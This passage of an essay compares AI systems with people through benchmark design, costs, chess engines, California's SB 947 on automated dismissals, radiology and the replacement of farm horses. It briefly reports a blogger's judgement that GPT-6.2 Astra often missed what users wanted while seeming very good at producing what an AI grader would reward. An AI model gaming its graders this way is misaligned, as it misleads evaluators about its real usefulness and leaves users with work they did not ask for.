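| ARC-AGI-3, provider's harness | 97.7% | – | 99.9% | – |

Fable 5.2 therefore does not lead Opus 5.5, Astra or Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on every task. Gemini 4 Carbon beats it on AutomationBench. Fable 5.2 may still be the best of the four overall, because its losses to Opus 5.5 and Astra are mostly small and would need a lot of weight to put either model ahead.

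OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra eight days later. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), the company said the model scored 5.5 points higher than Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at about 5% of the cost. Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, while Fable 5.2's covered 113 because the leaderboard excluded nine tasks that had used a fallback model.

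To draw level over all 122 tasks, Fable 5.2 would have had to score about 75 points higher on the nine missing tasks than on the others (5.5 × 122 ÷ 9 ≈ 75). This is possible only if its reported score was about 25% or less. But GPT-6.2 Astra led Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points and GPT-6 Astra by 5.2, so Fable 5.2 must have been within a point of GPT-6 Astra, which scored 59.3% in September. Unless the scoring had changed a great deal, the exclusion can't account for the lead.

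GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't dominate Fable 5.2 either. According to the thezvi post *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Fable 5.2 still led the Artificial Analysis index at its maximum effort setting. At the setting just below, the leading models tied at 62.

### Who chose the questions?

Companies choose which results to announce, and they prefer flattering ones. thezvi says this of OpenAI's charts for GPT-6.2, and the same applies to Anthropic's main chart for Fable 5.2. If someone drew 38 tasks at random from all the tasks we care about, and Astra beat Sol at every one, we could be 95% confident that Astra was better at about 92% or more of the full set. We can't conclude this from OpenAI's 38 rows, because OpenAI didn't pick them at random.

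Benchmark designers often have the opposite bias, because they want to find what machines still can't do. The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI built Humanity's Last Exam from questions submitted by specialists in many subjects. They tested each question on several leading models of the time and kept only those the models got wrong, with an allowance for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions. Human experts then reviewed the remaining questions, and the final exam has 2,500.

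The rule makes sense for an exam that is supposed to stay difficult, but it would badly distort a comparison between those models and people. Suppose a model can answer 900 of 1,000 questions and a professor can answer 700. The rule removes the 900 questions the model got right. If the professor can answer 60 of the remaining 100, she wins 60 to 0, although the model can answer 200 more of the original questions than she can.

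Astra and Fable 5.1 came later and weren't used to select the exam's questions, so the comparison between them is fairer. But the exam contains a disproportionate number of questions that were hard for earlier models, and these may also be harder than average for their successors. Astra's score of 57.2% therefore doesn't mean that it would get 43% of ordinary expert questions wrong.

ARC Prize calibrated the difficulty of ARC-AGI-3 by testing the games on people, who can solve all of them. A perfect human score is therefore partly a result of the test's design, just as the first models' low scores on Humanity's Last Exam were partly a result of that exam's design. The ARC-AGI series is meant to measure the remaining gap between AI and general intelligence, and ARC Prize makes a new version when machines catch up with the old one. Repeatedly adding tasks that machines do badly is a good way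 to find their weaknesses, but it will never produce a representative sample of what minds do.

### Cost, tools and averages

Even a good list of tasks can omit the price of doing them. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* ranks Fable 5.2 first of 74 models on the intelligence index and last of 73 on cost. An average task on the index costs $26.54 and takes 44 minutes with Fable 5.2. Journal du Net puts the cost for GPT-6 Astra at about $6. If cost is on the list, no model can beat a cheaper one on every item, however badly the cheaper one does at everything else.

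People disagree about whether cost belongs on a list meant to measure intelligence. ARC Prize, like Lawrence, thinks intelligence involves solving problems efficiently, so its *Leaderboard* plots each model's score against its cost.

People were far cheaper than Astra at ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize paid its human testers $115 for a 90-minute session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they completed, or less than $18 a game. Astra's run, which scored 99.9%, cost $18,817. The benchmark has 135 games, 25 of them public, so the semi-private set that Astra played has at most 110 and the run cost at least $171 a game. The difference is much bigger if the human cost includes only the price of electricity equal to the energy the brain uses, which ARC Prize estimates at less than a tenth of a cent a game.

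Tools can also give one side an advantage. In a third harness, called PRO-LONG, Astra could run its own code. For a maze with guards and patrols, it wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict where the patrols would go. The human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad. As ARC Prize says, results from PRO-LONG measure the model and its tools together. For a fair comparison, we would have to give a good programmer the same software and probably much more than ten minutes a game.

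A single average can hide the tasks that a system lost. On a 2,500-question exam, Fable 5.1's lead over Astra would be 195 questions. But Fable 5.1 would have missed 875 questions, and Astra could have answered anywhere from none to all of those correctly. We can't tell from the two percentages whether Fable 5.1 knows nearly everything Astra does or whether each knows much that the other doesn't.

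ARC-AGI-3 scores have a similar problem. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the formula for each level as (human actions ÷ AI actions)<sup>2</sup>, with a maximum of 1. An AI that needs 100 actions where the human standard is 10 gets 1% for that level. A score of 62.7% could come from taking about 26% more actions than the human standard on every level, or from matching the standard on some levels and failing the others. A person who wanted help with an unfamiliar machine would much prefer the first AI.

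### One person or ten

ARC Prize's claim that humans can solve every game means that for each game, some people can solve it. No tester could have solved all 135 in one session, because a session covered only about nine. A group can have a perfect record even if its members are mediocre. If ten people each had an independent 60% chance of solving any given game, at least one would solve it 99.99% of the time.

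The human standard for speed also comes from a group of players rather than one person. In March, The Decoder described it as the number of actions used by the second-best of ten first-time players. For its comparison with Astra in September, ARC Prize used the median number among players who completed the level, which leaves out anyone who gave up. Suppose ten people finish a level in 20, 24, 28, 30, 34, 38, 40, 46, 52 and 60 actions, and an AI needs 30. The AI beats the median of 36, but compared with the second-best player, who took 24, it scores (24 ÷ 30)<sup>2</sup> = 64%.

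Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This is impressive, especially because ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines. But it isn't dominance, because Astra scored 98.6% at the same setting. Extra efficiency on one level can't make up for inefficiency on another, so Astra must have fallen short of the human standard on at least one level.

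Whether an AI system dominates an individual person depends heavily on which tasks are listed. A pocket calculator dominates nearly everyone on a list of long multiplications. OpenAI's table has no column for people, so it can't show whether Astra dominates any of them. On the academic rows, Astra would presumably dominate almost anybody, because hardly anyone can answer research-level questions in both mathematics and biology.

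If the list of tasks is broad enough, no current system does at least as well as an ordinary adult on every one. For example, a plumber can do better at reaching behind a sink and tightening a fitting by touch. Robotics scores rose from GPT-6 Astra's 29.8% to Fable 5.2's 64.9% in about two months, but those scores were for a simulated robot, and real plumbing is likely to be harder.

Avoiding being dominated isn't much of an achievement, since even the desert ant manages it. But the plumber has many advantages besides tightening fittings. For example, he or she can convince a worried customer that the ceiling won't fall in.

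### Is the best performer the most intelligent?

Chollet would not consider one system more intelligent than another just because it did better on every task in a long and fair list. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill, allowing for a system's prior knowledge, its experience and how different the new tasks are from the old. Developers can produce almost any level of skill at a given task by supplying enough built-in knowledge or training data. In his view, the skill then reflects what they supplied more than the system's intelligence.

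Chollet therefore thinks that comparing the highest skill two systems reach is not a comparison of their intelligence. A proper comparison has to meet three conditions:

- The systems must share a scope, meaning the range of tasks for which we compare them.
- We must set a level of skill and compare how efficiently each system reaches it.
- The systems must begin with similar prior knowledge.

The two violinists who play equally well, one after a year of study and the other after ten, meet the first two conditions. If the faster learner already played the viola, the pair doesn't meet the third, and we can't tell which of them is more intelligent in Chollet's sense.

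None of these conditions requires a shared purpose, so two violinists can meet them even if one wants a place in an orchestra and the other wants something to do in the evenings. But Chollet's standard is stricter than the one behind most benchmarks, and few comparisons between people and AI systems meet it.

ARC-AGI-3 comes closer than most benchmarks to controlling for prior knowledge and experience. Its games are new to the player and require only basic knowledge, such as the fact that objects persist. The score counts actions, which show how much experience the player needed. But experience is still hard to control for, because counting actions inside a game doesn't measure practice beforehand.

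The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, so the company could have trained the model on similar puzzles. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It did well on a game with common mechanics but scored below Opus 4.8 on one that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks the pattern fits training on similar puzzles, though his test can't show what data Anthropic used.

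Astra also came after the format was public, so the same doubt applies to its result. The human testers' prior experience varied too, since some had presumably played many more video games than others. It also isn't clear what it would mean for a person and a language model to have similar prior knowledge, when the person has spent decades seeing and handling things and the model was trained on more text than anyone could read. If we tried to remove either advantage, what remained would no longer be the person or the model we wanted to compare.

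### Why users care about skill

Chollet's distinction is useful, but people who ask whether a machine is smarter than them often want to know how skilled it is. Astra turned known software flaws into working attacks on every task in one benchmark, ExploitBench, when OpenAI tested it without the usual safeguards. Someone who runs a hospital's computer network has to consider how good such a model is at breaking in, even though it needed vastly more examples than a human hacker would have.

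The same applies to companies choosing between models and to the firms that sell them. OpenAI's standard for artificial general intelligence concerns performance at economically valuable work, so a system that learns very inefficiently could meet it if it had learned enough before it was put to work. ARC Prize's standard is the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. OpenAI could therefore call Astra generally intelligent while ARC Prize declined to, even if they agreed on every score.

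Chollet has a good answer when the work keeps changing. The hospital's network will get new software next year, and the attackers will find new flaws in it. A model that had only memorised old attacks would soon become less dangerous, but one that learned quickly would not. OpenAI therefore also tested Astra on flaws from the previous three months. Astra succeeded on 39.0% of these newer tasks, compared with 100% on the older benchmark, while Sol managed 5.5% and 78.5%. The newer tasks may have been harder, so we can't tell how much of the drop was due to unfamiliarity. Astra led Sol by 33.5 percentage points on the newer tasks and 21.5 on the older ones, which suggests that its improvement wasn't only a better memory for old attacks.

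Skill on a benchmark may also differ from the skill a user needs. thezvi found that GPT-6.2 Astra could solve extremely hard problems but often failed to work out what the user wanted, and that it seemed very good at producing what an AI grader would reward. This is one blogger's judgement, though he reports that most of the feedback he saw was also negative. If he is right, the model could lead on every task in OpenAI's chart and still fail a customer by writing an excellent twelve-page report when asked for a two-page summary.

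## Chess engines and the human world championship

Chess leaves little room for disputes like those over what Astra's scores measure. Both players are trying to win, and the rules determine who has won. People and programs therefore share the task goal completely, even if a program has no wish to win. It has also long been clear that programs play better. In May 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½ in a six-game match. Chess programs, known as engines, have improved enormously since then. Stockfish is free and one of the best, and its developers say it is stronger than any human even on old or low-end hardware.

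Yet Kasparov went home from the match still world champion. He lost the title only in 2000, to another man, Vladimir Kramnik.

### A queen for a knight

Chess players usually measure strength by Elo ratings. If one player's rating is d points higher than another's, the formula predicts that the stronger player will score an average of

1 ÷ (1 + 10<sup>−d/400</sup>)

points per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A lead of 100 points predicts 0.64 and a lead of 400 predicts 0.91. Only the difference matters, so adding 1,000 points to everybody's rating would not change a single prediction.

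A rating therefore means something only within a pool, a group of players who have played one another or have opponents in common. In Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), the grandmaster Larry Kaufman estimates how well a version of the Leela engine did at blitz, or fast chess, against human masters. Its results in the same games matched a rating of about 2582 on the blitz list of FIDE, the international chess federation, 2860 on the website Lichess and 3036 on Chess.com. If two players in one pool were 454 points apart, as the FIDE and Chess.com numbers are, the higher-rated player would be expected to score 93% against the other, but here both numbers belong to the same program.

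Engines mostly play each other, so they are rated separately from humans. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, rates Stockfish 18 at 4093 in one variant of chess and 3829 in another. Subtracting a grandmaster's FIDE rating, say 2800, from either number doesn't give Stockfish's lead over him.

A match between engines and people would connect their rating pools, but we would learn little about the size of the rating gap from an ordinary match. Suppose the engine won all 100 games. If draws never happened, an 800-point lead would produce that result more than one time in three, and a 2,000-point lead would produce it almost every time.

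Handicap games are more informative because people sometimes win them. In Kaufman's challenge, Leela began without its queen and its opponents began without one knight, a deficit that would normally justify Leela's resignation. Masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games, with three minutes each and an extra second per move. The first to finish ahead over 30 consecutive games would win $300. Only Jeffery Xiong managed it, with a total score of 20 to 14.

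People do better with more time to think. Blass (2025), in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, quotes Kaufman's report that the grandmaster Joel Benjamin was leading Leela 4–3 with one game left in a much slower match, where he had an extra knight in each game. But Leela is still the stronger player if a grandmaster needs an extra knight to compete with it. In the forum thread *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*, a contributor who appears to be Kaufman expects the version of Leela that specialises in playing a knight down to win every ordinary game against any human, except perhaps for one draw in many thousands.

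### Why Stockfish is not the champion

The 2026 world championship began in Geneva on 24 November. Gukesh Dommaraju of India, who won the title in 2024, was defending it against Javokhir Sindarov of Uzbekistan. Both were 20, the youngest pair ever to play for the title, according to ETV Bharat's *Game 6 Gukesh vs Sindarov* (2026). The match has up to 14 games, and the first player to reach 7½ points wins. Rediff's *World Chess Championship* (2026) reports that Sindarov led 5–3 after the eighth game, on 3 December.

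Stockfish would presumably beat both players, but the title is for the best human player. Much of the interest comes from things people find hard. After losing the sixth game, Gukesh said he couldn't recall his notes and was short of time. An engine doesn't forget its opening moves, so a match against one would be a different kind of contest. Engines have their own tournaments, which Stockfish's developers say it dominates.

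The rule also bars players from using engines, so good moves count towards the title only if the player finds them. If a player received Stockfish's moves through a hidden earpiece, he would play better chess than either finalist, but the organisers would disqualify him. Kaufman also refused to pay his $300 to anyone he suspected of using an engine, although the opponent was itself an engine.

People still play chess even though they can't beat the best machines. The world championship has a prize fund of $2.5 million. ChessBase's *World Championship Game 8* (2026) appears beside advertisements for a playing site with 20,000 players and for Fritz 21, an engine the company sells as a personal coach. Advertisements are weak evidence of how many people play, but they show what one seller expects people to want from an engine.

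### Witnesses, judges and fathers

Some roles are defined by their output. A shop that sells washing machines in Lisbon needs a manual in correct Portuguese, and if a program supplies one, the shop has everything it wanted from a translator. Other roles depend at least partly on who holds them. An engineer who studies the skid marks from a car crash may work out what happened far more accurately than a short-sighted, muddled witness, but she still isn't a witness, because she wasn't there. We can tell the two kinds of role apart by imagining that someone or something else produces exactly the same result and asking whether the role is still unfilled.

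A judge's position combines skill, authority and accountability. Suppose a program reads the papers in an eviction case and correctly decides that the tenant should leave, with better reasons than the judge would have given. The tenant still doesn't have to leave, because the program has no authority to order it. A legislature could give a program that authority, but making it answerable would be harder. A judge who takes a bribe can lose her post and her good name, and the tenant can demand that she explain her decision. Someone would have to answer for the program, perhaps the minister who installed it or the company that built it, and would then hold part of the judge's position.

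Being a parent or friend, like being a godfather, depends on a relationship, but how well someone does it can still matter. A father can neglect his child so badly that he loses custody. A stepfather can become a parent in all but name by spending years taking a child to school and nursing the child through fevers. But he earns that place only with the child he looks after, and being a better father than his neighbor gives him no claim to the neighbor's children.

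### Firing someone in California

California has reserved part of a manager's job for people. On 30 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, which applies from 1 July 2027. The act, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), forbids employers to "rely solely" on an automated decision system when disciplining or dismissing an employee. If an employer relies primarily on such a system, a human reviewer must corroborate the decision. The reviewer can use the system's own data or other evidence, such as personnel files and witness interviews. If the reviewer can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it.

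The National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* (2026) gives the example of a program that reads timecards and reports that an employee is often absent. If a reviewer checks her file and finds that she was on protected leave, the employer can't use the report to discipline or dismiss her.

The example supports the law by pointing to a mistake that a person could catch. In ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (2026), Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, also says that AI systems are prone to errors and bias, but he adds that AI must remain a tool that humans control. If programs came to make fewer mistakes than human reviewers, that would weaken his point about errors but not his point about control. The point about control also fits the text better, because the law makes no exception for accurate systems.

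The law leaves the decision to dismiss someone to humans, but an employer may still replace a department with software. If this leads to a mass layoff, another new law requires a notice headed "This notice is for a technology displacement", as The National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026) explains. AB 1979 gives some professionals more protection by forbidding hospitals and clinics to let AI replace a licensed professional's judgement, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*.

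### Is a faster problem-solver more than human?

People have long called chess engines superhuman, and many now use the word for AI in general. The philosopher Shannon Vallor objects to this in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* (2024). At a conference in 2023, she asked the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio how a system without conscious self-reflection, empathy or moral intelligence could become superhuman "merely by being a faster problem-solver".

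Vallor argues that exceeding people in speed or accuracy is different from being more than human. If we call a machine superhuman because it solves problems faster, we treat being human as a matter of solving problems. We then lose sight of what we care about most in people, which she thinks encourages a growing disregard for human agency and autonomy. She agrees with Bengio that powerful and unreliable AI systems are dangerous and need better governance, but she thinks he can make that case without the word "superhuman".

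In Chang's terms, "superhuman" leaves out the standard of comparison, and Vallor is right that listeners may supply a misleading one. The word is fairly harmless when the standard is stated. For example, people don't think less of a crane driver because the crane has superhuman strength. Bengio could reply that he means superhuman in the abilities that would make a system hard to control. A system with those abilities would be more alarming if it lacked empathy.

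Vallor also claims that the most ordinary human does vastly more than the most powerful AI system. She wrote this in May 2024, and AI systems have since learned to do much more. But her objection to the word depends on whether people have something important besides skill at tasks, such as the capacity to feel pain and joy, so it isn't answered by AI systems learning more tasks. She says that AI systems have no such capacity. Some philosophers would dispute that, and a chess rating couldn't settle the disagreement.

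Chess offers mild evidence against her fear that this kind of talk devalues people. Engines have been better than people for decades, and spectators still care which of two young men wins in Geneva. The way people talk about players has changed, though. ETV Bharat's *World Chess Championship* (2026) praises Gukesh for his ability to "calculate like a machine". He can take that as a compliment, but a warehouse worker whose employer knows her mainly by her parcels per hour has more to fear from being reduced to her tasks, because she may lose her job over that number.

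### A title without the influence

A reserved position lasts only as long as people keep the rule that reserves it and value the person who holds it. Elletson (2025), in *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*, reports that Newsom vetoed an earlier No Robo Bosses Act a year before he signed this one, because he thought it too broad. The earlier bill would also have covered hiring and promotion. Under the new law, a union can waive the protection in a collective agreement if the agreement includes its own protection from algorithmic management. A later legislature could also repeal the law. The chess title is no more secure, because if the public came to prefer engine tournaments, the human champion might keep the title but lose most of the audience.

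A title can also survive while influence moves elsewhere, as when a king signs whatever his ministers put in front of him. In chess, engines are already the main authority on which move is best. Defector's *Javokhir Sindarov Is Putting The Pressure On Gukesh Dommaraju* (2026) describes how players spend months before a match preparing variations and have to understand why "the moves your file tells you to play" are good. Players generally build those files with engines' help. When The Asian Age's *World Chess Championship 2026* (2026) discusses one of Gukesh's moves in the first game, it gives the engine's suggestions first and then an idea from two grandmasters.

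Something similar could happen to managers. In an OECD survey cited by ITPro, 90% of the American managers polled said they had at least one tool for automated management. Suppose such a tool recommends 200 dismissals and a manager has eight hours to review them, or 2.4 minutes for each. The law allows her to check each recommendation against the same data the tool used. She might still catch some mistakes if she is careful, but she might approve the whole list if she is tired. The employer could also deny relying "primarily" on the tool, a term the law does not define, according to The National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026).

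Chess rules protect the world champion better than California's SB 947 protects managers, because they ban engines during the game. Sindarov can learn from engines beforehand, but he has to find the moves himself once his preparation runs out, so the ban preserves his work as well as his title. SB 947 allows the machine to take part and adds a person, which may preserve only the manager's title.

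A position reserved for humans is real even though it depends on people continuing to recognize it. Banknotes also lose their value if people stop accepting them, but they still buy groceries. However, a human signature may show very little about who actually makes the decisions, which is what matters to anyone worried about losing control to machines.

### The cuckoo in the nest

A living being's standpoint doesn't depend on a rule in this way. No rule makes Gukesh mind losing, and FIDE couldn't make Stockfish mind losing by changing the regulations.

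Playing better couldn't give an engine Gukesh's standpoint either, just as heating the shed well didn't give the heater the hen's interest in warmth. Gukesh also couldn't lose his standpoint by playing badly, since an old champion with dementia who no longer knows how a knight moves still has an interest in being warm and unafraid.

A machine's performance might be evidence that it has a standpoint too, for instance if it tried hard to avoid damage when nobody had trained or told it to. That evidence would need checking, since a machine can protect itself without feeling anything. But even if the machine had a standpoint, it would be the machine's own. Identical twins with the same talents are still two people, and one can be in pain while the other is comfortable.

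This may be part of what people mean when they say that natural and artificial intelligence can't be ranked. Nobody has a standpoint because they are better at something than others, so a ranking can't determine who has one. But that is no reason to doubt that Stockfish plays better chess than Gukesh.

It also doesn't protect living beings from losing everything else. A newly hatched cuckoo pushes a reed warbler's chicks out of the nest and gets all the food the parents bring. It has taken the chicks' place, and it may be better at getting fed than they were. But their interest in being fed didn't pass to the cuckoo, which was already hungry itself.

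## Radiologists and working horses: when better performance takes over a job

A job is easier to lose than a title or a parent's place in a family, because employers are usually free to switch to a better or cheaper way of getting the work done. Yet radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans, still have their jobs ten years after a famous prediction that AI would outdo them. American farm horses were replaced by tractors, even though tractors were worse than horses at many things.

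### A forecast from 2016

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, said that people should stop training radiologists. Inside Story quotes him as saying it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten. He was making a claim about performance and a claim about jobs, and the two have turned out differently.

The claim about jobs has been wrong so far. Mousa reports in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* that American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training posts in diagnostic radiology in 2025, 4% more than the year before, and that vacancy rates were the highest ever. Fortune (2026) reports about 4,333 open listings for radiologists in March 2026, which took 130 days on average to fill. It puts the average salary at $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year. Mousa gives $520,000, which is probably the previous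 year's figure, and says it was over 48% more than in 2015. Consumer prices rose by about a third over those ten years, so the real increase was much smaller.

WFTV's *Are radiologists in demand?* cites an unnamed study that counted about 37,500 radiologists in the United States and projected 47,000 by 2055, a rise of 25%. The article projects that demand for imaging will grow by up to 27% over the same period. If both projections are right, the current shortage will persist but barely worsen. *This job has become the ultimate case study* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects 5% growth in radiology employment between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations.

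Some reports of a shortage are about the technologists who perform scans, not the radiologists who interpret them. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, says the San Francisco Bay Area has about 600 fewer of these technologists than expected. The American population is also ageing and more people have health insurance than before, so demand for radiologists might have grown even faster without AI.

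### Mammograms, prostate scans and hard cases

Hinton's claim about performance is partly true, depending on the scan and on how researchers score the answers.

The largest of the recent tests took place in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (2026), Gommers, Hernström and colleagues randomly assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to AI-supported screening. According to Lund University, the AI gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it. It also marked suspicious areas for them.

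The trial mainly measured how many women had a cancer diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one was due. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for double reading, and both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. ecancer reports a 12% reduction in cancers diagnosed between screenings, but the confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The trial showed that AI support was about as safe as double reading on this measure, and it may be safer.

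An interim analysis in 2023 found that AI reduced the number of readings by 44%. Double reading requires 200 readings for every 100 women, so this leaves 112. If each scan had one or two readers, about 88 women had one and 12 had two. A radiologist still looked at every mammogram, so the trial compared radiologists who had AI with radiologists who didn't, and didn't measure how AI would do alone.

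A study of prostate scans did test AI alone. *What a Large Prostate MRI Study Reveals About AI* (Hall, 2026) describes a program trained on 18,471 scans and tested on three other groups of patients. Given a man with cancer and a man without, the program gave the man with cancer the higher score 84% to 89% of the time, depending on the group. In two of the groups, it agreed with the standard diagnosis about 15 percentage points more often than radiologists working without AI did.

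The researchers nonetheless concluded only that the program was comparable to radiologists. When they fixed the score at which it would recommend a biopsy, the program found 26% more high-grade cancers in one screening group but more than doubled the number of unnecessary biopsies. Suppose the radiologists found 50 such cancers and ordered 40 unnecessary biopsies. The program would find 63 cancers, but more than 40 additional men would have a needle put into the prostate unnecessarily. A doctor and a patient might reasonably disagree about whether that is an improvement. In another group, the program found about as many cancers as radiologists with 19% fewer unnecessary biopsies, which is an improvement however one weighs finding cancers against avoiding biopsies.

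General-purpose chatbots have done worse on difficult cases. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) tested four qualified radiologists, four trainees and five AI models on 50 hard images. The radiologists scored 83%, the trainees 45% and the best model, GPT-5, 30%. *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Singh, 2025) reports that Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 51% on the same test two months later. The test may have favoured people slightly, because the two radiologists who chose the cases included only conditions that both had come across in the previous five years.

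In a second version of the test, with 200 cases and 16 models, each reader also had to state how confident they were. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* explains that a confident correct answer earned full points, a confident mistake lost the same number, and "I don't know" scored zero. The radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. But on accuracy alone, the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, was nearly level with the radiologists.

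Both results can be true because the scoring subtracts points for confident wrong answers. Each of the 200 cases is worth up to 10 points, for a maximum of 2,000. Suppose two readers each get 120 cases right. One is fully confident about all 200 and scores 1,200 − 800 = 400. The other admits not knowing the remaining 80 and scores 1,200. A hospital would much prefer the second reader, because it can send those 80 scans to somebody else. Newer versions of the models in this test have since come out, so the gap may be smaller now.

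Miki, Hirano and colleagues (2026) report in *AI achieves board-level performance on the Japan diagnostic radiology board examination* that AI has met the exam standard Japan expects of its qualified radiologists. AI is better than radiologists at some kinds of image reading and worse at others, so it doesn't dominate them even at this part of their work.

### Why hospitals still hire radiologists

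Reading images is also a smaller part of the job than Hinton's forecast suggests. Mousa cites a 2012 study of three hospitals in which radiologists spent 36% of their time reading images. They spent the rest supervising scans, advising other doctors, teaching and deciding which scans patients needed. One of her readers objects that many radiologists now work from home and hardly ever speak to a patient, so the 36% figure may be out of date.

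Even if that figure is still accurate, the work radiologists do besides reading images can't explain why hospitals want more of them. Suppose a department employs 100 radiologists and AI takes over all the image reading. The remaining work would keep only 64 of them busy. The number of scans would have to rise by about 56% (100 ÷ 64 ≈ 1.56) for the hospital to need all 100, assuming the other work grew at the same rate.

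An increase of that size has happened before. In the early 2000s, hospitals replaced film with digital images, and within a year radiologists' productivity at Vancouver General rose by 27% for plain X-rays and 98% for CT scans. The wait for emergency patients' results fell from 76 hours to 38. Doctors responded by ordering more scans, and between 2000 and 2008 the number per 1,000 insured Americans rose by 60%. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, in which using something more efficiently increases demand so much that total use goes up. Mousa says no radiologists lost their jobs.

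Regulation also protects the job. By early 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration had approved 1,357 medical devices that use AI, and 1,041 of them were for radiology. Most imaging software is approved only to assist a doctor, who must still read the scan and sign the report. The makers of a program that works without a doctor must also show that it will reject any scan it can't handle. IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes, is one of the few programs approved to work alone, and only for adults not already diagnosed with that damage.

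Hospitals also need someone to be liable. Mistaken diagnoses account for about a third of malpractice payouts in the United States, and insurers worry that one faulty program could harm thousands of patients before anybody noticed. Many policies therefore cover only diagnoses that a licensed doctor has reviewed. As with California's rule about dismissals, the employer has to pay a person to sign off, however good the software is.

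Software that does well in tests has often disappointed in clinics. Mousa reports that a program's accuracy can drop by up to 20 percentage points at a hospital that didn't supply its training data. A radiologist told her about a model that mistakes surgical staples for bleeding.

An earlier generation of software for reading mammograms had the same problem. It did well in trials, and by 2010 American clinics used it on about 74% of mammograms. But in a study of 430,000 mammograms, clinics that adopted the software did 20% more biopsies and did not find more cancers. The software may even have made some doctors less careful. In a 2004 experiment, specialists with computer prompts found about half the cancers, while others who read the same films without prompts found 68%. Many in the first group apparently assumed that a film without a prompt was clear.

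The Swedish trial is evidence that the newer software can work well in practice, since it did so in an ordinary screening programme with more than 50,000 women in each group. For mammograms at least, the gap between performance in tests and in the clinic is now a weaker reason to expect radiologists to keep all their present work. The reader who doubted the 36% figure thinks regulation and insurers' payment rules have protected radiologists more than rising demand has. That reader expects software developers, who have no such protection, to be affected differently. Both views seem plausible, though the rules can't explain why doctors order so many more scans than they did in 2000.

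Machines have taken over other work much faster. Mousa reports that they make 94% of the decisions about removing posts on Facebook and 98% on Instagram. A mistake there usually does less harm than a missed tumour, and no doctor has to approve the decision.

### Twenty-six million horses

The US Department of Agriculture counted about 26 million horses and mules on American farms in the late 1910s. By 1960 there were about 3 million, and the number of tractors had grown from almost none to more than 4 million. Cars and lorries replaced horses in towns during the same period.

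For most of the nineteenth century, machines had created more work for horses. The historian Ann Norton Greene describes in *Horses at Work* (2008) how steam power increased the need for horses in America. A railway could carry far more grain than wagons could, but horses still had to haul the grain to the station. An observer in 1900 could have concluded from seventy years of railways and a growing number of horses that engines created work for horses. The evidence about radiologists is similar, and it covers only ten years. Mousa herself says a sharp increase in what AI can do could change this pattern.

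Unlike a horse, a tractor couldn't eat grass, heal a cut, reproduce or find its own way home. Early tractors were also so poor at weeding between rows of growing crops that many farmers kept horses for that job after buying a tractor for ploughing. But a tractor pulled harder, didn't get tired and used no fuel in winter when there was nothing to pull. Horses had to be fed all year, which took about a quarter of America's harvested cropland in the 1910s.

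The tractor also had none of the horse's purposes. A horse wants grass, rest and the company of other horses, and tractors didn't compete with it for any of these. The farmer wanted a ploughed field and decided which of them would plough it, so the comparison that mattered used his standard. The tractor could therefore replace the horse without sharing a purpose with it.

The change was slow partly because early tractors were bad. Manuelli and Seshadri (2014) found in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion* that improvements in tractors and changes in farm wages can explain why adoption took decades, without assuming that farmers were stubborn or ignorant. A fall from 26 million to 3 million over about 42 years is roughly 5% a year. If a horse works for fifteen years, about 7% of horses retire each year. Farmers could therefore have managed this decline just by breeding fewer replacements, though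 they also sent many horses to slaughter.

Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists would have worked in the same way, because an occupation can shrink without dismissals if fewer people enter it. Jones worries that AI may be having a similar effect in other jobs by taking over the routine tasks on which beginners used to learn. He runs a training programme and gives no figures for the effect, but the worry is reasonable, because a count of experienced workers would not show it for years.

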